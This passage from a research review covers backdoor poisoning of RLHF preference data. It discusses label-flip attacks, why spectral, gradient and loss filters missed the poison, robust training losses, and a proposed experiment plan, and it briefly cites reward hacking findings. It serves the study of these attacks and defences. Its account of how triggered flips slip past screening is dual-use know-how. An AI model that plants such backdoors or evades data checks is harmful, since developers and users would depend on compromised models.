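With 25% honest errors, D is 1.10 and the result is 1.77. With 5% errors, D is 2.94 and the result is 3.89. At the lower error rate, the attacker would therefore need about 2.2 times as many flipped labels, or passes through them, to make the reward model indifferent on triggered prompts. Real reward models are more complicated, but the calculation shows why consistent poison doesn't automatically become more powerful when the honest labels improve.

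*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives a minimum number of label flips for an attack, which only partly supports this argument. The minimum grows with how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's goal, and honest labels pull harder when they agree than when they partly cancel out. But if a separate feature represents the trigger and no honest comparison contains the trigger, honest labels don't affect that feature, and the minimum offers little protection.

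Flipped labels are also easier to find when honest annotators make fewer mistakes. Suppose attackers flip 2,127 labels and a second person checks the whole dataset without error. If honest annotators mislabeled 25% of the other 40,403 comparisons, the checker would find about 10,100 honest errors along with the flips, and only 17% of the bad labels would be malicious. If they mislabeled 5%, there would be about 2,020 honest errors, and just over half of the bad labels would be malicious. A developer would then have far fewer suspicious cases to investigate and could more easily see a pattern such as a repeated word.

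An attacker can avoid attention by flipping only pairs whose answers seem almost equally good, as Wang and colleagues did with RankPoison. This works well for an attack on answer length but less well for a jailbreak, which needs pairs that differ obviously in harmfulness. Disagreements about whether to refuse seem to be uncommon in general-purpose data. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal was a factor in only 4% to 5% of the disagreements they examined.

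Clean labels matter for the finished model even when nobody is attacking it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels reduced a model's performance by as much as 30%, measured by how often its answers beat a competitor's. The finished model can therefore be more sensitive to label noise than its reward model's accuracy suggests, which weakens the argument that RLHF in general is robust because it tolerates noise.

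### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have repeated the same poisoning attack on datasets that differ only in annotation quality. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all poisoned Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so the weaknesses of those labels affect the main results of all three studies. The arguments about cleaner data are therefore based on calculations and experiments with random noise.

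PoisonBench might provide the missing evidence, because Fu and colleagues used two datasets of different quality. Crowdworkers labelled the Anthropic data, while GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback. Nvidia's 2025 review of preference datasets rates the Anthropic data's quality as poor and UltraFeedback's as moderate.

But Fu and colleagues used content injection on the Anthropic data and label flips on UltraFeedback, with different poisoning shares and measures of success. The lower scores of some models on UltraFeedback therefore don't mean that better labels made those models safer.

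Running the same attack on both datasets wouldn't isolate the effect of annotation quality either. The Anthropic set has about 160,800 comparisons and the UltraFeedback set about 62,000, and they contain different prompts and answers from different models. Any of these differences could change how easily a model learns a backdoor, even if the labels in both were equally accurate.

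## Finding or tolerating bad labels after collection

After collection, a developer can screen the labels and remove or recheck suspicious comparisons before training. The developer can also choose a training method that tolerates some bad labels.

### Flagging suspicious comparisons

A developer can recheck the labels with a trusted reward model. In the burglary example, the flipped label would have a loss of 1.70 instead of 0.20, which makes the comparison suspicious. But the trusted model must not have been trained on the suspect data, because a reward model that has already learned the trigger gives flipped and correct labels the same low loss.

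The larger problem is that honest labels also disagree with a good reward model, and there are far more of them. Suppose attackers poison 0.5% of a dataset, and the filter flags every poisoned label along with 30% of the honest ones. For each poisoned label, it flags

$$\frac{0.995 \times 0.30}{0.005} \approx 60$$

honest ones. The table shows how this number changes with the poisoning share and the rate of honest disagreement.

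| Poisoning share | 30% of honest labels flagged | 15% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.95 |

A real filter would also miss some of the poison. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7B reward model disagreed with about 27% of held-out labels. If 212 randomly chosen labels in their dataset were flipped, a filter using this model would catch about 155 of them, miss 57, and flag 11,400 unflipped labels. Rechecking everything it flagged would take about 390 hours at two minutes per comparison. If the model disagreed with only 5% of unflipped labels and caught 95% of the flips, rechecking would take about 77 hours. With cleaner labels, the filter raises fewer false alarms, and a reward model trained on them misses fewer flips.

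A developer could also look for patterns among the flagged comparisons instead of judging them one at a time. In this example, the filter flags 155 of the 212 prompts that contain the trigger, but it would flag only about 57 of 212 prompts that contain a harmless word. The difference is about 15 standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance even in a search through tens of thousands of words. This calculation assumes that the trigger rarely appears in honest prompts.

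An annotator's record can reveal a problem in the same way. In the earlier example, an attacker who flipped a tenth of their labels agreed with honest annotators 74% of the time instead of 80%. After 100 comparisons, the standard error on the lower figure is about 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be luck. After 1,000, it is about 1.4 points, and luck is unlikely. But some honest annotators are less accurate or have unusual tastes, and more data won't distinguish them from an attacker, so a person would have to read the disputed comparisons.

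### Anomaly detection on poisoned comparisons

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on data that was 5% poisoned. All three look for training examples that a model processes unusually, and they came from research on other kinds of machine learning, mostly image classification.

Spectral filtering uses the model's last-layer representation of each example. In image classifiers, a backdoor produces such a strong signal that poisoned examples separate from clean ones along the direction in which the representations vary most. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in a language model, even after it had learned a universal backdoor.

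Another filter grouped examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the model. It relies on poisoned examples forming small clusters of their own early in training. On a Llama 7B model, the researchers tried 5 and 10 clusters after two, three and four epochs. The only clusters that were mostly poison had one to five examples, so deleting them would have made almost no difference.

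The last filter removed the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss, and it missed most of the poison. We'd expect this if the model has learned the backdoor, because flipped comparisons would then no longer have a high loss. Removing the comparisons with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the flips that the attacker had selected with a clean copy of the model, but it failed on randomly selected flips. If this filter also removed 10% of the data, about 850 of the 2,127 selected flips would remain, or 2.2% of the remaining data. That is well above the 0.5% at which selected flips were effective in the same researchers' attack experiments.

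Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the poisoned comparisons for their effect on training, not to avoid detection, yet the filters still failed. In each test, the researchers examined the model trained on the poisoned data, so the results don't rule out screening with a separate, trusted model.

### Looking inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognize, such as a refusal. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the comparisons that most affect a reward model's judgement of safety.

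They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' internal activity. For each feature, they calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity in the preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. A comparison gets a high safety score if its preferred answer activates the safe features and its rejected answer activates the unsafe ones.

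Shi and colleagues tested whether these scores identify influential comparisons by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring ones and training new reward models. The table shows the results on the safety section of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Before any flips, the smaller model scored 92.3 and the larger one 94.9.

| Model | Labels flipped | Random selection | Selected by reward gap | Selected by SAFER |
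|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.5% | 93.2 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| 1B | 5% | 92.8 | 77.7 | 71.8 |
| 3B | 0.5% | 94.7 | 93.2 | 86.9 |
| 3B | 5% | 93.9 | 81.1 | 75.1 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the 1B model's score on ordinary chat fell from 89.4 to 57.5 when the flips were chosen by reward gap, but rose slightly to 91.3 when they were chosen by SAFER. So SAFER's features isolate safety from general quality. These flips had no trigger and damaged the reward model's judgement on all prompts. Choosing them required the whole dataset.

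A defender could use the same score to filter the data. Flipping a comparison reverses the sign of its safety score, so the most damaging flips would have the lowest scores and the filter would remove them first. This works only if the reward model and the autoencoder are free of the backdoor.

Shi and colleagues tested a filter that removes the lowest-scoring comparisons, but they applied it to the original datasets, which contained ordinary errors and no planted flips. Removing 4% of the data raised safety scores modestly, from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3B model. The 1B model's gain of 1.9 points is only slightly larger than the 1.8-point range, from 91.2 to 93.0, across runs that removed comparisons at random. The paper also gives two different scores for the 1B model with 8% removed, 93.4 and 92.9.

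*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to triggered poisoning. It describes a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's, along with paraphrases and misleading phrases that also make a reward model change its preference. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize reversed preferences from the difference between the two answers' features. The reversed cases were easy to distinguish in these features but almost impossible to distinguish in the model's raw internal activity, which may help explain why spectral filtering failed for Pathmanathan and colleagues.

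The paper also proposes two ways to repair the scores without retraining the reward model. One suppresses the features that become more active when the trigger or another disturbance is present, and the other learns a correction for each answer. According to the paper, both substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy while preserving normal performance.

The researchers calibrated the defence by comparing inputs with and without the disturbance to find the features to suppress, but a developer who suspects poisoning doesn't know the trigger. Searching for words that appear unusually often in flagged comparisons could supply candidate triggers. The test backdoor also copied a design from 2023, so it represents an attacker who didn't know about this defence.

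### Training losses that expect errors

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed a version of DPO for noisy labels in *Provably Robust DPO*. It assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, independently of the others. If ℓ(m) is the ordinary DPO loss for a comparison in which the preferred answer leads by m, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

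The subtracted term cancels the average effect of the errors. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and contributes ℓ_ε(m), or flipped with probability ε and contributes ℓ_ε(−m). The average of the two, weighted by probability, is exactly ℓ(m), the loss on clean data. For log-linear policies and data that covers the relevant answers well, the trained policy is guaranteed to approach the best one as the number of comparisons grows. The error bound is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large as with clean labels. At an error rate of 30%, that factor is 2.5, which a developer could offset with about six times as many comparisons.

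A triggered attack violates the assumption, because all its flips fall on prompts with the trigger. The correction can even make the backdoor stronger, because the loss treats the attackers' consistent labels as a true preference that random errors have partly hidden. Suppose 75% of labels favour the safe answer on ordinary prompts, only 25% do on triggered prompts, and the developer sets ε to 5%. The best score gap rises from 1.10 to 1.25 on both kinds of prompt, favouring the safe answer on ordinary prompts and the harmful one on triggered prompts.

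In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues compared this method with DPO and three alternatives. Their alignment deterioration attack, this time using Anthropic's data, aimed to make Llama-2 7B's answers less helpful or less harmless. The table gives attack success, again measured as a drop in a reward model's score.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 |
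| Robust DPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 |

Robust DPO reduced the average success of the attack by less than 5% and slightly increased the damage to helpfulness. SLiC-HF and SimPO, which weren't designed to handle noise, did slightly better. This fits the explanation that a loss designed for random errors offers little protection against flipped labels that all share a trigger.

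IPO (identity preference optimization) did best, averaging about 24% lower than DPO. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers, while IPO trains toward a fixed gap, so a group of consistent labels can't keep pushing the model further. Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that IPO overfits less.

IPO's advantage on helpfulness may be partly misleading. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned IPO model's helpfulness differed from the clean model's by 21.4 points, compared with 12.3 for DPO. The published measure doesn't give the direction of the change. If both scores fell, the trigger lowered helpfulness by only 8 more points under IPO and 25 more under DPO. IPO would then have made the backdoor less specific to the trigger while allowing considerable damage to ordinary answers. The harmlessness result is more encouraging, because the IPO model differed from the clean model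 by less than 2 points without the trigger.

### Guarantees against deliberate corruption

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) allows an attacker to choose which comparisons to corrupt, up to a limited share of the data, instead of assuming that errors are random. The method estimates a range of reward functions that could explain the data, then searches for a policy that performs well even under the least favourable one. Its guarantee also requires the data to cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

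A triggered attack can stay within that limit, but the guarantee covers only average performance. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, failing on every triggered prompt barely lowers a policy's average performance. Coverage of triggered prompts is also poor, because the attackers may have supplied every comparison that contains the trigger.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses the fact that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a constant amount. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are wrong. The score is β times the distance between the two answers' features. The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version reduces their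 weight instead.

If S is the sum of the K highest scores, N the number of comparisons and δ the highest score left after trimming, the paper's general bound on the gradient error is

$$\frac{S}{N} + K\delta\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-K}\right)$$

The first part of the bound comes mostly from discarding data. But with no defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N, so this bound is never better than the one for ordinary DPO. Trimming can still help in practice if the remaining comparisons resemble the full dataset, and the paper reports that it helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. In a jailbreak attack, these would probably include many that pair a refusal with a harmful answer, which also teach a model most clearly to refuse.

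The bound covers any choice of up to K flips, so it holds even if the attacker knows the defence. It can also cover a triggered attack if we compare the result with training on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with honest labels. However, the proof applies to log-linear policies, and the paper's tests of other policies used only small models.

Some datasets may resist an attack without any special training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives conditions under which no set of K flips can produce the attacker's chosen policy. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1 and an honest gradient of length 100, an attack needed at least 500 flips. If no two flips had effects more than 10% aligned, the effects would add up less efficiently, and the paper's stronger condition would rule out any attack with up to 1,576 flips. However, a single pair of nearly identical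 comparisons would lower that limit to about 500, and large datasets are likely to contain such pairs.

*TPO* (2026) tests another robust version of preference training, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped either at random or according to a margin. Those shares are much higher than a few annotators could normally flip, and the test doesn't cover backdoors because the attack leaves the prompts unchanged.

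## Experiments that would settle the question

No published study varies model size, poison count, dataset size and label quality separately while keeping the attack the same. The experiments proposed below would do that. They extend the 2023 design with methods from later studies, and a pilot experiment might change the proposed numbers.

### The core experiment

Using a single model family would remove many of the differences that make models hard to compare. Qwen-2.5 is a good candidate because its open models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Fu and colleagues have already attacked six of them using DPO. Each policy would start as a pretrained-only base model and go through SFT on the same examples and refusals. The attacker would use one trigger and always mark the more harmful answer as preferred.

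| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Policy size | 3B, 14B, 72B |
| Reward model size | 3B, 14B, 72B |
| Comparisons in the dataset | 10,000 or 40,000 |
| Poisoned comparisons | 0, 500 or 2,000 |
| Honest labels | One crowdworker, the majority of three crowdworkers, or three experts who discuss disagreements |

Anthropic's harmlessness data is large enough for both dataset sizes and already has one crowdworker's label for each comparison. Testing every combination once would take 162 training runs, and testing each five times would take 810.

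The dataset sizes and poison counts separate the number of poisoned examples from their share. A dataset of 10,000 with 500 poisoned comparisons has the same share, 5%, as a dataset of 40,000 with 2,000. The same 500 comparisons make up only 1.25% of the larger dataset. Researchers could then fit an equation such as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_\pi \log N_\pi + b_r \log N_r + c\,(\log k - \theta \log n) + e\,q$$

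Here p is the attack success rate, N_π and N_r are the sizes of the policy and the reward model, k is the number of poisoned comparisons, n is the size of the dataset, and q is the error rate of the honest labels. Positive b_π and b_r would mean that size helps the attacker. The number of poisoned comparisons needed for a given success rate is proportional to n^θ, where θ is 0 if only the number of poisoned comparisons matters, 1 if only their share of the dataset matters, and 0.5 in the square-root case described earlier.

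Training length could change the answer, because one pass through a larger dataset involves more updates. The experiment should therefore train on each dataset twice, once for a full pass and once for a fixed number of updates. If the number of poisoned examples matters with a full pass (θ near 0) and their share matters with fixed updates (θ near 1), both sides of the dispute could be right about their own training schedules.

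The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Expected result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The share matters | 500 poisoned comparisons in 10,000 work as well as 2,000 in 40,000 | 500 work equally well in both datasets |
| The number matters | 500 work equally well in both datasets | Success falls clearly in the larger dataset |
| Size helps the attacker | A larger reward model or policy needs less poison | The amount needed stays the same or rises with the size of either model |
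| Size helps the defender | A larger policy needs more poison, even if it starts out complying as often as a smaller one | The difference disappears when the starting rates match |
| Cleaner labels help the attacker | The same poisoned labels work better among expert labels | They work equally well or worse |
| Cleaner labels help the defender | The same poisoned labels work worse among expert labels | They work equally well or better |

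The results could differ between the reward model and the policy, so each prediction needs testing on both. Training the same policies with DPO would help explain any difference, because DPO's training data already contains harmful answers, while under PPO the policy has to generate them before they can be reinforced. If larger policies resist poisoning under PPO but not under DPO, the likely reason is that they generate too few harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

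### Controls

Every combination of model sizes, dataset and labels needs a control run without poisoned data. Testing the resulting clean model with the trigger would show whether the word itself affects its answers. Another control would add the trigger to 2,000 training prompts but leave their labels unchanged, so any change in behaviour would come from the word and not from flipped labels.

The tests should also include strings that resemble the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues measured how often a model behaved normally when given a string similar to the trigger. Fu and colleagues found that a backdoor can spread to triggers absent from the training data. They marked poisoned comparisons with the year 2024 or 2025 and clean ones with 2022 or 2023. Llama-3 8B's helpfulness score was about 27 for the poisoned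 years and about 63 for the clean ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although no training example mentioned those years.

Rando and Tramèr disagree with Sanderson and colleagues about whether the attack works with clean SFT data, so half of the policies should start from clean SFT data and half from SFT data that contains poisoned examples. Before PPO begins, researchers should measure how often each policy complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger. The same refusal training may affect a 3B and a 72B model differently. Adding or removing refusal examples could make their starting compliance rates similar, which would separate the effect of size from that of safety training.

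At least some runs should compare answers generated by the policy under attack, which the 2023 experiments did not do. These answers would need new labels, but they would show whether a well-behaved policy produces enough harmful answers for an attacker to reward.

To test the effect of label quality, researchers would redo the honest labels on the same prompts and answers and leave the attacker's labels unchanged. If they created the poison by flipping the honest labels, as in 2023, the attacker's accuracy would change too. Adding random errors to expert labels would be cheaper, but real annotators make more mistakes on difficult comparisons, so random errors can't fully replace human ones.

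### What 224 prompts can and can't measure

Rando and Tramèr tested each policy on 224 prompts. If a policy complies with half of them, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{224}} \approx 0.065$$

or about 6.5 percentage points either way. The difference between two policies has a margin of about 9 points if they answer different prompts. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces it. If a policy complies with none of the 224, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, since

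$$1 - 0.05^{1/224} \approx 0.013$$

A 1.3% failure rate could matter in a widely used product. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 prompts with no successful attacks.

More prompts give a more precise measurement of one trained model, but they don't show what would happen if the researchers trained it again. Training depends on random choices, such as the order of the data and the answers the policy tries, which are fixed by a number called the random seed. Pallakonda and colleagues' repeated runs showed that these choices can matter a great deal.

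Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of an estimated average around 50% would then be as follows.

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 20.3 points |
| 1 | 22,400 | 20.0 points |
| 5 | 224 | 9.1 points |
| 20 | 224 | 4.5 points |

Doing five training runs instead of one would more than halve the error, while using a hundred times as many prompts would barely reduce it. Even with five runs, the 95% margin is about 25 points, because researchers also have to use those runs to estimate how much results vary between runs. Twenty runs would reduce the margin to about 9.5 points.

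Near the threshold, some runs may acquire the backdoor and others may not. If one run fails, the chance of success on another could still be as high as 95%. Five failures in a row lower that limit to 45%, and twenty lower it to 14%. Rando and Tramèr report one result for each policy size at 4% poison. Even if we count the 7B and 13B failures as two runs of the same experiment, the attack could succeed up to 78% of the time at 4% poison. Their 5% threshold may therefore be partly due to chance.

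Published experiments rarely include enough repeats. Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 pretraining configurations with three seeds and ran each fine-tuning experiment five times. This was enough to show large, consistent effects, but detecting a small effect of model size would take more runs. Each repeat should use a new random selection of poisoned comparisons and a newly trained reward model, because both can affect the result. Using the same selections at every model size would make the sizes easier to compare.

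### Measuring the reward model and the policy

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* found that a model trained with DPO can learn to prefer the attacker's answers and still not write them. Experiments therefore need to measure the reward model and the policy separately.

Researchers should record how often the reward model ranks the safe answer first and how large the score gap is, with and without the trigger. They should do this on both held-out human comparisons and answers that the policy writes. PPO uses only the scores of the policy's own answers, which may look nothing like the answers in the human data. A reward model could reverse its preferences on Anthropic's pairs and still fail to reward the harmful answers that the policy produces. This might help explain the sudden change between 4% and 5% poison reported in 2023.

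Researchers should log how many harmful answers the policy writes to triggered prompts during training, and the scores those answers receive. This takes almost no extra work and would directly test the idea that a lack of such answers protects the policy. If that idea is right, the runs in which harmful answers appear early should be the ones that end with a backdoor.

The experiments should also sample several answers to each prompt from the finished policy. Rando and Tramèr had their models choose the most likely token at every step, which gives a single fixed answer. A model that complied in 10% of sampled answers could appear completely safe in that test, but a user who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

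Both the 2023 study and Sanderson and colleagues used an unpoisoned reward model to score harm. This takes few resources, and Rando and Tramèr sensibly removed the trigger before scoring so that it couldn't affect the result. But reward models make mistakes, and the policy was trained against another reward model built from much the same data. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the policy can learn to produce it, and the scores will make the policy look safer than it is.

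Comparing model sizes is also difficult because Sanderson and colleagues scored each policy with a reward model built from that policy's own base model. A score of −5 for a 1.7B policy may therefore not mean the same as −5 for an 8B policy.

Human ratings would avoid most of these problems if the raters didn't know which model wrote an answer or whether the prompt had contained the trigger. They could mark each answer as a refusal, agreement without useful help, or real help. Sanderson and colleagues' attack success rate combines the last two. An AI judge could rate the remaining answers once researchers had checked it against the human ratings for every model size.

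### Harmless payloads

A payload is the behaviour that a backdoor switches on. A 72B model that gives useful answers to any dangerous request would be a hazard in itself, so most runs should use a harmless payload. Earlier studies have used gibberish, switching to German, and mentions of a brand. But none of these has to overcome a learned refusal, which is the main obstacle for a jailbreak backdoor.

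Researchers could test poisoning on an artificial refusal. They would train a model to refuse all questions about gardening, then collect honest comparisons that prefer those refusals and poisoned comparisons that prefer a gardening answer when the trigger is present. The two sets would compete much as they do in a jailbreak attack, but a successful attack would produce only gardening advice. The researchers would also know the correct label for every comparison, so they could set the rate of annotation errors exactly.

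This substitute would still leave important questions open, because only recent training would discourage the model from answering gardening questions, whereas pretraining may also discourage answers about violence or fraud. Gardening answers also can't show whether a backdoored model would give competent help with a crime. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* acknowledges a similar limit, because its attack makes the model produce one fixed command. The researchers don't know whether an attacker could as durably plant behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as hiding a different flaw in every program.

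Some runs would therefore need to use harmful requests. If model size, dataset and labels affect the gardening and jailbreak attacks in the same way at 3B and 14B, the gardening results at 72B become more credible. Researchers should follow Sanderson and colleagues in keeping the jailbroken models on isolated computers and not releasing them.

Harmless payloads can have side effects too. In PoisonBench, an attack that made Qwen-1.5 14B mention Trump lowered the general quality of its answers when the trigger was present. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the clean model's answer as more harmless than the reference answer 63% of the time, but the poisoned model's 30% of the time. Every run should therefore include a general test of safety and helpfulness.

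### Existing models and the 2024 competition

Researchers can build on published code and models. Rando and Tramèr released their code and their most important poisoned reward models and policies. Sanderson and colleagues published code for attacks on SFT, DPO and PPO, and Fu and colleagues published code for a harmless attack on DPO.

The 2024 competition added five policies whose triggers varied in length and readability, from "ILoveAppleJuice" to a string of punctuation and digits. Rando and colleagues released an unpoisoned reward model, 42,000 training examples, 500 validation examples and code for scoring a suspected trigger. They kept another 2,300 examples private for the final evaluation.

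For each model, teams had to find a short string that made its answers as harmful as possible. The five models' average rewards summed to 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team's strings brought the sum down to −33.4, about 91% of the full drop. For one model, the team's string produced lower scores than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. Searching for harmful strings can therefore reveal a weakness without identifying the attacker's trigger, which is another reason to run the same search on clean models.

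The competition's models are useful for testing detection methods, but they can't settle the question of size or label quality. All five have the same size, training data and poisoning rate, and the suite has no clean policy for measuring a detection method's false alarm rate. Rando and colleagues suggested testing whether backdoors are harder to find at lower poisoning rates. Adding clean policies and policies trained at poisoning rates of 3%, 5% and 10% would make that possible, and repeated runs would also allow the suite to be used to study thresholds.

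The competition also showed that useful work can require little computing power. Two of the three winning teams relied on grants of 500 Swiss francs each, enough for about 100 hours on an A100 graphics processor (GPU). The organizers were less sure that such competitions are worth the effort of running them, and doubted that the findings contribute much to frontier research.

### Cost and order

One PPO run takes roughly one H100 GPU-hour per billion parameters. This assumes 40,000 prompts with sequences of 512 tokens, the limit Sanderson and colleagues used, and a GPU working at about a tenth of its peak speed. When the policy and reward model are the same size, PPO needs about 18 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: 2 to write the answer, 4 to score it with the starting model and the reward model, and 12 to train the policy and a helper network that predicts the score.

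Doubling this to cover SFT, the reward model and testing gives two GPU-hours per billion parameters, or 14 GPU-hours for a 7B model and 144 for a 72B one. If the two models differ in size, their average size gives a reasonable estimate. The competition organizers budgeted about 5 Swiss francs per GPU-hour in 2024 for the older A100. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, a 7B run would cost $70 and a 72B run $720.

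All 810 runs of the core experiment would take about 30,000 GPU-hours and cost $150,000. Collecting three crowdworker and three expert judgements on each of 40,000 comparisons would take 8,000 hours at two minutes per judgement. If crowdworkers earned $25 an hour and experts $75, these labels would cost $400,000.

Smaller experiments could answer much of the question before the full experiment is run. The table ranks them by how much each would resolve for its cost, though the ranking is partly a matter of judgement. The first six rows that involve training runs assume 20 repeats of each condition. Costs exclude staff time, failed runs and, except for the full experiment, clean runs.

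| Rank | Experiment | What it would resolve | Rough cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the 7B attack at 3%, 4% and 5% poison | Whether the 5% threshold is real, and how many repeats other experiments need | $4,000 | University group |
| 2 | Vary poison count and dataset size separately at 7B | Whether the number or the share matters | $4,000 | University group |
| 3 | Use one existing label or several on the same comparisons | Whether label quality affects an attack with a harmless payload | $700 | University group |
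| 4 | Have people rate answers from the released 2023 models | How well reward-model scores measure harm | $2,000 | University group |
| 5 | Vary policy and reward model size separately at 3B and 14B, with clean and poisoned SFT | Which model's size matters, and whether the attack needs poisoned SFT data | $14,000 | Well-equipped university group |
| 6 | Add 72B policies and reward models | Whether the trend continues in larger models | $32,000 | Large laboratory or government institute |
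| 7 | Relabel 10,000 harmlessness comparisons at two higher quality levels | Whether better labels protect against a jailbreak backdoor | $101,000 | Developer or funded consortium |
| 8 | Run the full core experiment | Whether size, dilution and label quality affect one another | $550,000 | Developer or funded consortium |

Repeating the 7B attack comes first because a difference between model sizes is hard to interpret until researchers know how much identical runs vary. The experiment with existing labels needs no new annotation because MultiPref already has four judgements on each comparison. Researchers could train one set of models on a single randomly chosen judgement and another on the combined judgement. MultiPref contains few disagreements about refusals, so this experiment would be a better test of an attack on style or brand mentions than of a jailbreak.

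The top six experiments would together cost about $57,000, a little over half the price of relabelling 10,000 comparisons. The real total could be several times higher, because PPO is hard to tune and the settings that work at 3B may fail at 72B.

Access to enough GPUs at once may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Sanderson and colleagues used one H100 for each SFT run and two for each DPO or PPO run, which many university groups can manage. Fully training a 72B policy and an equally large helper network would need at least 30 H100s just to hold both in memory. LoRA would reduce this number but also change the experiment.

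*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what training a still larger model requires. At Amazon, Chang and colleagues trained an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token, through SFT and several stages of reinforcement learning that ended with RLHF. SFT ran on 512 GPUs. The reinforcement learning stages used 8 to 32 machines, or 64 to 256 GPUs if each machine had eight, as in SFT. Chang and colleagues consider the recipe affordable for teams outside the leading AI companies. Because it relies on public data and open software, another laboratory could poison the comparisons in such a pipeline without access to private data.

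Results from smaller models can't replace the 72B test, because trends can reverse as models grow. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* predicts that production models will be at least as vulnerable as the small ones it tested. But *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a different kind of training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and in none of the runs at 70 billion. The 70B result came from only ten runs, and the training involved no planted backdoor, but it shows the risk of extrapolating from small models.

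AI developers could test label quality at lower cost because they already have comparisons with several judgements, records of who made them, and answers from their current models. They could insert simulated attackers into copies of this data and measure how many poisoned labels pass their usual checks before training begins. Outside researchers can't run that test on public data, which usually lacks the rejected labels and the annotators' full records. Developers could keep the comparisons private as long as they published the number of flipped labels before and after checking, the dataset's size and the annotators' rate of agreement.
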